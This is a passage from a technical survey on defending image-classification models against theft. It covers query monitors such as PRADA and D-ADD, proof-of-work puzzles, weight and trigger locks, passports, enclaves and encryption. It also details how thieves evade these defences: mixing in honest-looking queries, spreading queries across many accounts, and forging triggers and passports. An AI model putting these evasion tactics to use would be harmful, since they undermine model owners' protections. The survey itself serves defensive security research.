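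Here $x_{(i)}$ are the distances in increasing order, $\bar{x}$ is their mean, and the constants $a_i$ are derived from the ordered values expected in a sample from a normal distribution. A $W$ near 1 means the distances fit a normal distribution well, and the server flags the account if $W$ falls below a threshold.

With a threshold of 0.96 on handwritten digits, the test caught two attacks of this kind after 120 and 130 queries and raised no false alarms. On traffic signs, a threshold of 0.87 avoided false alarms but missed one attack, because the attack's large steps happened to match the natural spread of distances. Raising the threshold to 0.94 caught that attack after 440 queries but also caused many false alarms for customers who sent successive photographs of the same sign, as a self-driving car might.

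PRADA can be added to any finished model. It needs no training data, but it does need some honest traffic to set the threshold and 1 to 30 MB of memory per account. However, KnockoffNets uses unaltered photographs, and the distances between them look as natural as those between a customer's queries. When Yao and colleagues tested PRADA on batches of 500 queries, it flagged 97% to 100% of batches from attacks that alter images, but at most 39% from attacks that use natural photographs. On CIFAR10, it flagged 28% of KnockoffNets batches and 36% of honest ones.

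### How D-ADD scores an account

*Defense Against Model Stealing Based on Account-Aware Distribution Discrepancy* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes D-ADD, a defence that compares an account's queries with the model's training data. It uses the features that the model computes just before its final layer. The owner runs the training images through the model once and, for each class $c$, stores the mean of the features, $\mu_c^r$, and their covariance matrix, $\Sigma_c^r$, which describes how they vary together.

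The server also keeps a sliding window with the features of each account's latest $N$ queries. When a query arrives, the server groups the window by predicted class and computes the same statistics for each group, $\mu_c^a$ and $\Sigma_c^a$. It then measures how far they are from the stored ones, using the squared Fréchet distance:

$$d_c = \|\mu_c^r - \mu_c^a\|^2 + \text{tr}\left[\Sigma_c^r + \Sigma_c^a - 2\left(\Sigma_c^r \Sigma_c^a\right)^{1/2}\right]$$

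where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term compares the averages and the second compares the spreads. With a single feature, $d_c$ is just the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. Suppose the training cats have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. A customer's cats, with a mean of 5.2 and a standard deviation of 0.9, give $0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05$. A thief's sofas and lamps, which the model also labels "cat", might have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, giving $4 + 1 = 5$.

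The account's score weights each class by its share of the window, where $|X_c|$ is the number of queries in class $c$:

$$\text{score} = \sum_c \frac{|X_c|}{N}\, d_c$$

If the score is too high, the server returns a random label. Mei and colleagues also tried comparing the whole window with the whole training set, but this worked badly for honest customers whose queries covered only a few of the classes.

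The defence adds less than 5 milliseconds to a query. A window of 64 queries with 256 features each takes 64 KB, so 1 GB is enough for 16,384 accounts. The owner needs the original training data, or class statistics saved before deleting it, but doesn't have to retrain the model or collect examples of attacks.

### Detection results

The table shows the share of a thief's queries that pass as honest when the server accepts 95% of honest queries. Mei and colleagues call this the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, because they count honest queries as positives. In many other papers, a false positive is an honest query that the server flags.

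| Model | Honest queries | Thief's queries | Confidence check | PRADA | D-ADD | D-ADD's window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 | 34.5% | 95.5% | 0% | 8 |
| CIFAR100 | CIFAR100 | CIFAR10 | 60.1% | 70.2% | 11.11% | 256 |
| Flowers | Flowers | Indoor scenes | 51.2% | 17.7% | 0% | 32 |
| CIFAR10 | Similar photos from another source | CIFAR100 | 57.8% | 49.2% | 1.1% | 16 |
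| Digits | Digits from another source | Clothing | 56.8% | 100% | 8.0% | 16 |
| Digits | Only three of those digits | Clothing | 57.6% | 25.1% | 14.5% | 16 |

The confidence check flags queries on which the model is unsure. D-ADD does far better than either alternative, but 11.11% of the thief's queries still passed in the CIFAR100 case, even with a window of 256 queries. With 100 classes, that window holds only two or three queries per class, which is very few for estimating a covariance matrix.

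Mei and colleagues then ran full theft attacks. KnockoffNets surrogates of the CIFAR10 model reached 10.3% accuracy, no better than guessing, compared with 87.1% without a defence and 77.2% under Adaptive Misinformation. On CIFAR100, surrogate accuracy fell from 49.3% to 5.2%. Hard labels didn't help the thief, because the label itself is random. In an attack that uses artificial images and hard labels, surrogate accuracy on CIFAR10 fell from 89.0% to 10.9%. Customers lost at most 0.09 points of accuracy, so the threshold must have been more lenient than in the table, where the server rejects 5% of honest queries.

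The customers in the theft tests sent ordinary test images from the model's own dataset, so the 0.09-point figure is weak evidence about customers whose images differ from the training data. The random labels may also reveal the defence. If the server draws a new label each time, a thief can send the same image twice, see that the answers differ, and move to another account.

### Whether thieves' queries really look unusual

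D-ADD assumes that honest users' queries resemble the training data more than a thief's do. Mei and colleagues call this their fundamental assumption, and they justify it by arguing that someone with plenty of suitable images would have no reason to steal the model.

That argument overlooks the cost of labels. A thief may have thousands of chest scans but no radiologist to label them, and can use the victim's answers as labels instead. Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, tested such a thief on a CIFAR10 model with 95.6% accuracy. The thief sent 8,000 images from the model's own domain, then trained a surrogate on the answers and another 8,000 unlabelled images. The surrogate reached 91.7% accuracy. D-ADD would be unlikely to flag those in-domain queries.

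The assumption also fails when the model's task is broad. Atli and colleagues trained a filter to distinguish the kind of images a victim's model is meant for from the thief's ImageNet photographs. It caught 99% of the thief's queries to models for traffic signs and eye disease, and 93% for birds, while accepting about the same share of honest queries. For a model covering the 256 everyday objects in Caltech, it caught only 63% of the thief's queries and accepted 56% of honest ones. About 42% of the Caltech classes also appear in ImageNet, so the thief and the customers often submit photographs of the same things. Atli and colleagues conclude that no detector of unusual queries can stop a thief who has enough images from the right domain.

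Honest customers can also break the assumption by sending images unlike the training data. The last three rows of the table test this, but two of them compare handwritten digits with pictures of clothing, which are easy to tell apart. An extended version of the paper, *D-ADD*, adds a step that adjusts for shifts in the customers' images.

### Mixing in honest-looking images

A thief who knows about D-ADD can hide unusual queries among honest-looking ones. Mei and colleagues suppose that the thief has $H$ honest-looking images and that an account passes if they make up at least $x$% of its window. The thief's best plan is to follow each honest-looking image with $M = \lceil 100/x \rceil - 1$ unusual ones. The number of queries that then get a true answer is

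$$\text{missed} = \begin{cases} N \times H & \text{if } N \le M \\ (1 + M) \times H & \text{if } N \ge M + 1 \end{cases}$$

With $H = 500$ and $x = 10$, $M$ is 9. A window of 5 lets through 2,500 queries, because the server catches the thief again once the honest-looking image has left the window. A window of 64 lets through all 5,000. Mei and colleagues conclude that smaller windows are more robust, but the theft tests used windows of 64 and 256, and at 64 the window size only helps if $x$ is below about 1.6. In practice, the protection depends on $x$ being large. If half of the window has to look honest, the thief gets only one extra answer for each honest-looking image.

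The experiments covered mixtures in which up to 10% of the queries were honest-looking, but no larger shares. With 5,000 honest-looking images in the mix, the CIFAR10 surrogate reached 25.9% accuracy, compared with 89.3% without the defence. Sending only those 5,000 images gave 70.8%. Mei and colleagues count this as a success because mixing gave the thief a less accurate copy. However, a thief with 5,000 suitable images can still get a usable copy by sending only those.

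Padding also works against other detectors, but Juuti and colleagues estimate that evading PRADA takes 3 to 10 dummy queries for each useful one, and that the dummy queries are hard to construct.

### Dividing queries among accounts

A thief can also open many accounts and send a few queries from each. Juuti and colleagues concede that this defeats PRADA, and *FlowGuard* (Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026) confirmed it on a CIFAR10 model attacked with artificial images. PRADA detected about 84% of 200 queries from one account but none when 100 accounts sent two each, because it needs 100 queries from an account to begin testing.

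Mei and colleagues did not test D-ADD against queries split across accounts. It should work better than PRADA in that case, because it can measure even a short run of unusual images. On CIFAR10 a window of 8 queries was enough, so a thief with 50,000 queries would need more than 7,000 accounts to keep each one below that number. On CIFAR100, the thief would need about 200 accounts to keep each one below the full window of 256 queries.

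Yao and colleagues designed their detector, FDINet, to find accounts that work together. The owner picks typical training images for each class, and the server measures how far each query's features lie from those of the images at five depths of the network. A small classifier trained on these distances flags suspicious accounts. The server then compares the flagged accounts in pairs with a statistical test, and treats two accounts as partners if their queries' distances do not differ significantly.

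This identified partners with over 91% accuracy among 100 simulated accounts. But each account sent 50,000 queries, enough for a complete theft, so the thief gained nothing by dividing the work. With only a few queries per account, the test would rarely find a significant difference and would tend to treat any two flagged accounts as partners. The classifier also had an advantage, because in three of the four tasks its training examples of suspicious images came from the same collection that the natural-image thieves used. When Schwarzer and colleagues tested FDINet, it flagged 53% of honest queries and did no better than guessing against one of two attacks.

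Another solution is to judge each query by itself, regardless of which account sent it. The filter that Atli and colleagues built does this, as does FlowGuard, which uses a generative model trained on the owner's data to estimate how probable each image is and blocks improbable ones. FlowGuard caught 96.5% and 100% of the queries in two attacks, however many accounts the thief used, but it also blocked 17% of honest queries. Schwarzer and colleagues ran each FlowGuard test only once and used only artificial images, which are easier to recognise than the natural photographs KnockoffNets uses. For chat services, Khilar (2026) found in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* that monitoring single accounts catches essentially none of a campaign split across many accounts.

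A service can also make accounts expensive. Atli and colleagues consider charging every customer in advance for more than 100,000 queries, which would make a large set of accounts unaffordable but also exclude customers who need only a few answers.

### Making the client solve a puzzle

Dziedzic and colleagues give every client the true answer, but only after the client has done some computing. The server sends a random string, and the client has to find an ending for it such that the hash of the whole string starts with $k$ zero bits. The client can only find one by trial and error, which takes $2^k$ attempts on average, so each extra zero bit doubles the work. The server can check the solution with a single hash.

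The difficulty depends on how much the account's queries reveal. To estimate this, the owner divides the training data among many "teacher" models, 50 for CIFAR10, and lets them vote on each query. If they agree, the answer depends little on any particular training image and reveals little about the data. The estimate starts from the probability that random noise added to the votes would change the winner, which is at most

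$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i \ne i^*} \text{erfc}\left(\frac{n_{i^*} - n_i}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where $n_i$ is the number of votes for class $i$, $i^*$ is the class with the most votes, $\sigma$ is the amount of noise, and erfc is a function that falls quickly towards zero. With $\sigma = 2$, a vote of 45 to 5 gives practically zero, while a vote of 26 to 24 gives 0.24. The server adds up the resulting privacy cost over all of the account's queries and subtracts what an honest customer would have run up with the same number. The time needed for the puzzle rises exponentially with the difference.

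| Sender of queries to a CIFAR10 model | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Accuracy of a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest customer | 9,000 | 2.5 minutes | 3.0 minutes | 65.7% |
| KnockoffNets thief | 30,000 | 8.2 minutes | 24 hours | 87.8% |
| Thief with artificial images | 20 million | 3.7 days | 34 days | 87.2% |
| Thief with images from the model's domain | 8,000 | 2.2 minutes | 2.7 minutes | 91.7% |

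Honest customers waited up to 23% longer across the three tasks in the main comparison, within the twofold limit that Dziedzic and colleagues had set. The KnockoffNets attack took 174 times as long in the case shown, and between 40 and 289 times as long on two digit-recognition tasks. Despite these delays, the thief still gets a good copy after one day of computing. The puzzles barely slow the thief with suitable images, who gets the best copy of all, so this defence shares D-ADD's main weakness.

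Dividing queries among several accounts helps the attacker here too, because each new account starts with no accumulated cost. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest calculating the cost of each query separately but leave this to future work. The scheme keeps every answer accurate and does not change the protected model. However, the owner needs the original training data to train the teachers, and the server has to run all of them on every query.

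### Why edge devices rule these defences out

The owner can't see queries on an edge device, so the device would have to monitor them itself. Juuti and colleagues suggest that blocking would work well for a model that serves one client on isolated hardware, and a trusted runtime could in principle keep the query history. But a thief could get a clean history by switching to another device or resetting the device's storage. A hospital whose scanner changed might also trigger a false alarm and receive random labels, with nobody able to review the error.

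Puzzles are also a problem on edge devices, because the device would have to run the teacher models as well as the protected model. If it also had to solve the puzzles, its slow processor would delay honest users, while a thief could pass the puzzles to a faster machine.

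## Locks that need retraining, encryption or secure hardware

A lock does not depend on monitoring queries, so an owner can use one on a device they cannot monitor. The credential that unlocks the model may be a secret number, a pattern added to each image, or a signal from a particular chip. A thief who can only send queries and has no credential gets useless answers. Most published attacks on locks therefore assume the thief has stolen the model file and can retrain the weights or search for the secret.

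### Encrypting the weights

*Deep-Lock* (Alam, Saha and colleagues, 2020) encrypts every weight of a finished model. It uses S-boxes, the lookup tables that standard ciphers use to replace one group of bits with another, and derives all the keys from one master key. Without the master key, the weights stay scrambled. The owner needs no data or retraining, so this is a plug-in defence. Alam and colleagues report that fine-tuning does not repair the encrypted model. They published an extended version as *NN-Lock* (2022).

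The scheme adds work at run time because the device has to decrypt the weights for every query. Alam and colleagues call it lightweight, but Pei and colleagues rate its overhead as high and consider it unsuitable for real-time use on edge devices. A device could instead decrypt the weights once and keep them in memory. This would add almost no work to each query, but anyone who could read that memory would have the original model.

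*A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning* (2026) hides far fewer numbers. The owner rescales parts of the network so that its outputs are wrong unless a later step multiplies them by a recovery coefficient, $1/\alpha_j$. The owner splits this coefficient into two factors:

$$\frac{1}{\alpha_j} = r_{emb,j} \cdot r_{key,j}$$

The model stores $r_{emb,j}$, while $r_{key,j}$ comes from a keyed hash and is sent to each user in an encrypted credential. If $\alpha_j = 4$, the coefficient is 0.25, so with a key factor of 0.8 the model stores 0.25 / 0.8 = 0.3125. The extra multiplication should add very little computation to a query. But a thief with the model file and some labelled images could probably estimate the missing factors by training only those few numbers. The owner can make this harder, though not impossible, by using a separate factor for every output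 feature.

### Altering or removing a few important weights

Xue, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *AdvParams*, disable a model by changing a few dozen weights. The owner takes 300 labelled images, picks a layer, and finds the weight $w$ whose gradient is steepest, meaning that a small change to it affects the loss most. They then move that weight in the direction that makes the model worse:

$$\eta = \theta \cdot \text{sign}\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\right) \cdot \big(\max W - \min W\big)$$

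Here $W$ is the set of weights in the layer and $\theta$ is 0.07, so each step covers 7% of the layer's range. A limit keeps the new value within the normal range so it does not stand out. The owner repeats this until the loss passes a threshold. The credential lists the altered positions and the amounts added. An authorised device subtracts these amounts when it loads the model.

With AdvParams, Xue and colleagues changed 47 of 850,864 weights on CIFAR10 and 48 of more than 23 million on traffic signs. The method needs no retraining, and the 300 images it uses only have to resemble the training data. It is therefore a plug-in lock, although Pei and colleagues list it as requiring retraining and the original dataset. It adds no computation to a query.

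The table shows how much accuracy a thief with the file can recover. The fine-tuning attack used about 1,000 labelled images. In the adaptive attack, the thief reruns the owner's procedure on the locked model to guess which weights changed and by how much.

| Task | Original model | Locked | After fine-tuning | After adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 91.0% | 10.4% | 51.1% | 56.3% |
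| CIFAR10 | 92.0% | 10.9% | 43.8% | 62.0% |
| Traffic signs | 94.9% | 6.9% | 61.7% | 63.9% |

Xue and colleagues count these results as robust because the thief does not regain full accuracy. But accuracy was still rising when they stopped fine-tuning after 100 passes over the data. They also tested the two attacks separately, though a thief could combine them.

An owner can also undo the lock by accident when fine-tuning the model for a product update. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, locked a digit-recognition model with AdvParams and then fine-tuned it for other tasks. On CIFAR10, the fine-tuned model reached 91.8% accuracy without the credential and 94.3% with it. Two similar locks failed in much the same way. The owner would have to lock the model again and redistribute it after every update.

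Wang and colleagues designed AdaLoc to avoid this. The owner ranks the neurons in each layer by the sum of their absolute weights, sets the weights of the top 5% to zero, and keeps the removed values as the credential. This takes no data or training. For later updates, the owner trains only the removed weights and sends out a new credential. The rest of the file never changes, so it remains useless without the credential. After an update to CIFAR10, the model scored 91.3% with the credential and 10.0% without it. On CIFAR100, the figures were 88.9% and 1.0%. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, training only 5% of the neurons lowered accuracy by three points on CIFAR10 but raised it by 1.5 points on CIFAR100.

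Wang and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument. If the owner removes a fraction $\alpha$ of the weights from each of $L$ layers, an upper limit on the variance of the model's outputs shrinks by a factor of at least

$$(1 - \alpha)^L$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$ and 50 layers, that leaves under 8% of the original limit. But low variance does not guarantee low accuracy. Dividing every class score by ten, for example, reduces the variance but leaves the top class unchanged, so the experiments are better evidence than the bound.

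A thief who fine-tuned the locked models with 20% of the training data reached only 26.6% on CIFAR10 and 6.1% on CIFAR100. These figures are suspiciously low, because a new network trained on 20% of CIFAR10, or 10,000 labelled images, would normally do much better. One possible reason for the low figures is that fine-tuning cannot easily restore a neuron whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero, because its gradients are also zero. A thief can see where the zeros are and could replace them with small random numbers before fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not analyse thieves who exploit the rule for choosing the weights.

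### Training the model to need a trigger

An owner can reverse the technique behind trigger-set watermarks by training a model to give correct answers only to special inputs. In an early version by Pyone and others, which Xue and colleagues describe, the owner shuffles the pixels of every training image with a secret key, and users have to shuffle their images the same way.

Gao, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ModelLock*, use a text prompt as the credential. The owner picks a phrase such as "with oil pastel" and has a diffusion model, a type of image generator, redraw 95% of the training images accordingly. Each image $x$ becomes

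$$x' = (1 - \gamma)\,x + \gamma\, G(x, \text{prompt})$$

where $G$ produces the redrawn version and $\gamma$ sets how much of it to mix in. These images keep their correct labels. The owner leaves the remaining 5% unedited but assigns them to a meaningless extra class, then fine-tunes a public network on the whole set. The resulting model recognises objects in oil-pastel pictures but not in ordinary photographs. Across six datasets, average accuracy on unedited images fell from 93.9% to 5.7%.

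Pei and colleagues rate ModelLock's overhead as low, but that rating can only refer to the classifier. Users must also redraw every image before submitting it, which takes five steps of a diffusion model much larger than the classifier.

The prompt may also be easy to guess. Gao and colleagues choose it by showing a few training images to GPT-4V, a commercial model, and asking for suitable styles. They note that the number of styles is quite limited. A thief with similar images could ask the same question and try each suggestion. The thief would also need the same diffusion model and settings, so Gao and colleagues advise owners to customise the model with add-on weights.

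Some locks also use the trigger to identify the user. *Turn Passive to Active* (2023), a survey, describes a design in which a network hides a user's code in each image, making the trigger different for every image. The model works only when the code is present, and the owner can read the code to trace a leak. *SSAT* (2024) uses this kind of trigger and reports identifying the user every time on ImageNet and a set of face images. In *IDEA* (2024), the owner fine-tunes part of the model to give correct answers for images that contain a hidden user key, and trains two more parts to give poor answers for other images.

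### A trigger from a chip, with a certified bound

*Authority Backdoor* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes deriving the trigger from a physically unclonable function, a circuit whose tiny manufacturing variations give every chip a unique response. The device turns this response into a 3-by-3-pixel pattern and adds it to each image. During training, images with the pattern keep their correct labels, while images without it get random wrong ones. On CIFAR10, the locked model scored 94.1% with the pattern and 6.0% without it, compared with 94.2% for an unprotected model.

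A thief with the file does not need the chip. Yang and colleagues let an attacker search for any pattern $\Delta$, and any mask $m$ that places it on the image, that restore the model's accuracy:

$$\min_{m, \Delta} \; L\big(f((1 - m) \odot x + m \odot \Delta),\, y\big) + \lambda \|m\|_1$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The first term rewards correct answers, and the second keeps the pattern small. On CIFAR10, this restored the model's accuracy to 94.3%, slightly higher than with the genuine pattern. It also worked on CIFAR100 and traffic signs with all four architectures tested, and clearly failed in only two cases, both on Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset.

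Their remedy is randomised smoothing. The owner adds random noise to the training images, and for each query the device classifies many noisy copies and returns the most common answer. Smoothing comes with a mathematical guarantee that no change to an image smaller than

$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

can alter the answer. Here $\sigma$ is the amount of noise, $p_A$ is a lower bound on the share of copies that get the winning answer, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.9$ and $p_A = 0.9$, $R$ is 1.15.

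This guarantee cannot cover every useful trigger. The genuine pattern has to change the model's answer, so it must lie outside the radius, and so may a forged pattern of the same size. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a patch of 3 by 3 colour pixels can change an image by up to 5.2. Yang and colleagues do not report certified radii for their models. The practical evidence is that the search for a pattern stopped working, but authorised users also lost a lot of accuracy:

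| Model and task | Unprotected | Authorised user | No pattern | Thief's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR10 | 94.2% | 78.5% | 14.3% | 14.2% |
| ResNet-18, traffic signs | 99.1% | 62.8% | 14.6% | 14.2% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 56.3% | 18.5% | 12.2% | 12.9% |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR10 | 85.3% | 60.9% | 32.0% | 28.1% |

Few owners would accept a traffic-sign model that is wrong more than a third of the time. Yang and colleagues also report that fine-tuning did not remove the lock, but the thief in their experiment had only 100 images.

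### Passport layers

Many image networks contain normalisation layers, which keep the numbers passing through the network in a useful range. If $x_w$ is the output of a convolution with weights $W$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are its mean and standard deviation, the layer computes

$$\hat{x} = \gamma\, \frac{x_w - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

An ordinary file includes the scale $\gamma$ and the shift $\beta$. In a passport layer, the device calculates them from a secret called the passport, a pair of arrays $p_\gamma$ and $p_\beta$:

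$$\gamma = \text{Avg}(W \otimes p_\gamma), \qquad \beta = \text{Avg}(W \otimes p_\beta)$$

where $W \otimes p$ applies the layer's own convolution to the passport. Suppose a feature has the normalised values −1, 0 and 1 for three images, and the right passport gives $\gamma = 2$ and $\beta = 0.5$. The layer then passes on −1.5, 0.5 and 2.5. If a wrong passport gives $\gamma = -1$, the values become 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5, so the image with the strongest response now has the weakest.

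Fan and others introduced passports mainly to settle ownership disputes. During training, the owner also makes the signs of the $\gamma$ values encode a signature, such as a copyright notice. Xu, Cui and Chang (2025) explain in *CHIP* that in this early design, DeepIPR, customers received a version of the model that ran without a passport. The owner used the passport only to prove ownership, so the design worked as a watermark rather than a lock.

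A thief can forge a passport. Xu and colleagues gave an attacker the genuine passport and 30% of the training data, and the attacker searched for a very different passport that produced the same signature. The forgeries reproduced the signature almost perfectly in all five designs tested. In the four older designs, the model was also about as accurate with the forged passport as with the genuine one, so a judge could not tell who owned the model by checking its signature and accuracy.

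Later designs compute the signature as a hash of the passport. A forged passport produces the wrong hash, which in the tests matched only about half of the signature's bits, as a random guess would. But a new passport means a new signature, so the owner would have to train a separate model for every customer.

CHIP solves this with a chameleon hash. It takes a message $m$ and a number $r$, and works like an ordinary hash for anyone without a secret key. The holder of the key can choose a new message $m'$ and calculate a number $r'$ that gives the same result:

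$$CH(m, r) = CH(m', r')$$

The owner trains one master model with one signature, then makes a slightly different model for each customer, with a matching passport and certificate $r'$. Making these customer sets requires no data, and producing five took 6 to 10 minutes on one graphics card.

CHIP also feeds the passport's values directly into $\gamma$ and $\beta$, which ties each model to its own passport. Mismatched passports then gave less than 21% accuracy, whereas without this connection one customer's passport gave 92.5% on another customer's CIFAR10 model. The lock barely affects accuracy, but training takes 3.4 to 3.7 times as long as for an unprotected model, and queries about 1.3 times as long.

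The forgery tests address false ownership claims, since an attacker with the genuine passport can already use the model. To simulate a thief who has the file but no passport, Xu and colleagues tried only random passports, and the model gave useless answers. A more capable thief could discard the passport layers and learn $\gamma$ and $\beta$ directly, and the protected layers of the ResNet-18 models contain only about 5,000 of these values. Pei and colleagues fine-tuned an older passport model with 10% of the CIFAR10 training data and raised its accuracy to 54.9%.

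Xu and colleagues also propose CHIP for cloud services. The server checks the customer's passport and certificate against the signature, then runs the version of the model that works without a passport. CHIP accepted all 100 genuine credentials and rejected all 300 forged ones, but an ordinary login system could do the same job.

The following table compares the main locks:

| Lock | Secret | Where it takes effect | Retraining | Data needed | Extra work per query |
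|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-Lock | Master key | Decryption of the weights | None | None | Decrypting every weight |
| AdvParams | Positions and changes of a few dozen weights | Loading the model | None | 300 labelled images | None |
| AdaLoc | Weights of the top 5% of neurons | Restoring the weights in secure hardware | None to lock | None to lock | Depends on the hardware |
| ModelLock | Prompt, diffusion model and settings | Input image | Fine-tuning on edited images | Labelled training set | Redrawing the image |
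| SSAT | Hidden user code | Input image | Yes | Original training data | Hiding the code in the image |
| Authority Backdoor | Pattern from a chip | Input image | Whole model | Labelled training set | Adding the pattern, and many runs with smoothing |
| CHIP | Passport | Normalisation layers | Whole model | Labelled training set | About 30% more time |

### Secure enclaves

Most of these locks fail if the thief can read an authorised device's memory while it runs the model, because that memory holds the secret or the restored weights. A trusted execution environment, or secure enclave, is a part of a processor that isolates its code and data from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. Many enclaves can also prove to a remote server which program they are running. An owner can therefore send the weights, or the credential for a lock, only to an enclave that passes this check.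 The device's operator can then use the model but cannot read its weights or compute gradients from them.

Small devices have little secure memory, and Wang and colleagues put the amount available to an application at around 10 MB. ResNet-152, one of the networks they used, has about 60 million weights, which take up 240 MB at full precision. Five per cent of them would need 12 MB, or 6 MB at half precision, which is why AdaLoc puts only the credential in the enclave. *SEALing Neural Network Models in Secure Deep Learning Accelerators* (2020) uses a similar shortcut for specialised AI chips, leaving the smallest weights in each layer unencrypted because they contribute least to the model's accuracy.

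Data-centre hardware is less restricted. In a 2024 benchmark of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the company Phala Network found that enclave mode slowed most language-model queries by less than 7%. Most of the delay came from moving data between the main processor and the graphics chip.

Enclaves also have physical weaknesses. Pei and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both warn about side channels, such as power consumption. In 2025, researchers published two attacks, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, that use a small device placed between a server's processor and its memory. TEE.fail extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves with equipment costing less than $1,000. Both attacks require physical access to the machine, which is hard to get in a guarded data centre, but an operator who runs the model on their own premises already has it.

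### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption protects data without a trusted chip. It lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers, and decrypting the result gives the same answer as calculating with the originals. Usually the customer encrypts an input and the server runs the model on it without learning what it contains, but the server still has the weights in readable form.

An owner could instead encrypt the weights and let a customer's machine run the model. But in a standard scheme with one key, anyone who could decrypt the results could also decrypt the weights. The customer would therefore have to send every result back to the owner for decryption, losing much of the benefit of running the model locally.

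Running a network on encrypted data is also slow. HyPHEN, a 2023 system, took 1.4 seconds on a graphics card to classify a CIFAR10 image with a small network, and 14.7 seconds to classify an ImageNet photograph with a larger one. The same networks normally take milliseconds. Pei and colleagues consider the method impractical for edge devices that must respond in real time.

### Why authorised users can still copy the model

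An enclave hides the weights but returns the same answers as an unprotected model, so a customer with valid access can still copy it with KnockoffNets. Homomorphic encryption has the same limitation once someone decrypts the results.

A locked model's poor performance on ordinary images prevents extraction only by people without the credential. Gao and colleagues argue that it stops everyone, but a ModelLock customer can redraw every photograph with the prompt before submitting it, and a CHIP customer can query their own model with their own passport. An enclave could also limit queries or alter the answers, but these defences would have the same weaknesses as they do on a cloud service.

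## Locks added to a finished model

AdvParams, AdaLoc and the other plug-in locks described above store a damaged model and repair it when an authorised device loads it. After that, the device gives correct answers to anyone who can access it. Two newer locks check every image for a credential, so a single running model can work for authorised users and fail for everyone else. LymphNode, by Pei and colleagues, is a small plug-in that works on the model's internal features. *Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) mostly edits the model's existing weights.

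### Reading a code from the first layer

*LoneNeuron* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) used a secret pattern, similar to LymphNode's credential, for an attack. The attack hid one extra neuron behind a network's first layer. When the neuron detected the pattern, which was too faint for people to see, the network returned a class the attacker had chosen. Pei and colleagues use such a pattern to decide who gets correct answers.

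The first layer slides small filters over the image, and each filter produces one number, or feature, at every position. The plug-in reads one fine binary digit from each of 32 chosen features:

$$b_i = \lfloor 2^s F_i \rfloor \bmod 2$$

where $F_i$ is the feature and $s$ is the place of the digit after the binary point. With $s = 6$, the default in *LoneNeuron*, a feature of 0.700 gives $\lfloor 44.8 \rfloor = 44$, which is even, so the bit is 0. Raising the feature to 0.704 gives 45 and turns the bit into 1. The plug-in then compares all 32 bits with the owner's secret code $k$:

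$$a = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } b = k \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

To mark an image, software changes a few pixels slightly until the features match the code. *LoneNeuron* normally reads eight filters at each of four positions. Software that knows the code can solve one position at a time by random search, which takes about $2^8 = 256$ tries per position, or about 1,000 in all. Liu and colleagues needed about 1.5 seconds to find 1,000 different marks for a CIFAR10 image, and no pixel changed by more than 3 of its 256 brightness levels. When they asked students whether pairs of pictures looked identical, the students reported a difference for 4.5% of the marked pictures and 4.3% of exact duplicates.

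The marking software has to contain both the code and the weights of the first layer. If the owner retrains that layer, existing marks stop working and every user needs new software.

### A perturbation that is on by default

The owner prepares the second half of the plug-in before releasing the model. A channel is the set of features that one filter produces, and some channels matter more to the model's decisions than others. Pei and colleagues rank them by the size of the gradient of the loss with respect to each channel's weights $W_c$:

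$$g_c = \left\| \frac{\partial L}{\partial W_c} \right\|$$

They keep the top 60%, for example, and record the choice in a mask $M$, which is 1 for the chosen channels and 0 for the rest. The owner then looks for a single perturbation $\Delta$ that makes the model misclassify as many calibration images as possible. In outline, the search is

$$\max_{\Delta} \sum_x L\big(f(x;\, M \odot \Delta),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\Delta\|_\infty \le 2$$

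where $f(x;\, M \odot \Delta)$ is the model's answer when the perturbation is added to its features. The limit of 2 applies to each feature after normalisation, when features typically vary by about 1, so the change is large.

On the device, the plug-in adds this fixed perturbation to the features $h$ of every image unless the code matches:

$$h' = h + \lambda\,(1 - a)\,(M \odot \Delta)$$

With a valid credential, $a$ is 1 and the added term disappears. By setting the scale $\lambda$, the owner can choose how badly the model performs for everyone else, from slightly degraded to useless, without retraining. The only extra computation for each image is the check and one addition, so the plug-in adds only about a millisecond to a query.

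### Accuracy without a credential

Pei and colleagues took 2,000 test images from each dataset and marked half of them. The table gives the accuracy of six CIFAR10 models on the marked and unmarked images, by the number of channels the plug-in perturbs.

| Model | With credential | Without, 20% of channels | Without, 40% | Without, 60% | Without, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94.5% | 88.6% | 36.4% | 13.6% | 10.6% |
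| ResNet-50 | 95.8% | 79.2% | 47.8% | 25.6% | 9.0% |
| ViT-Tiny | 91.8% | 27.8% | 11.6% | 11.8% | 10.6% |
| ViT-Small | 89.4% | 13.6% | 10.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| DenseNet | 95.8% | 11.3% | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.0% |
| AlexNet | 90.5% | 11.0% | 11.5% | 9.8% | 9.0% |

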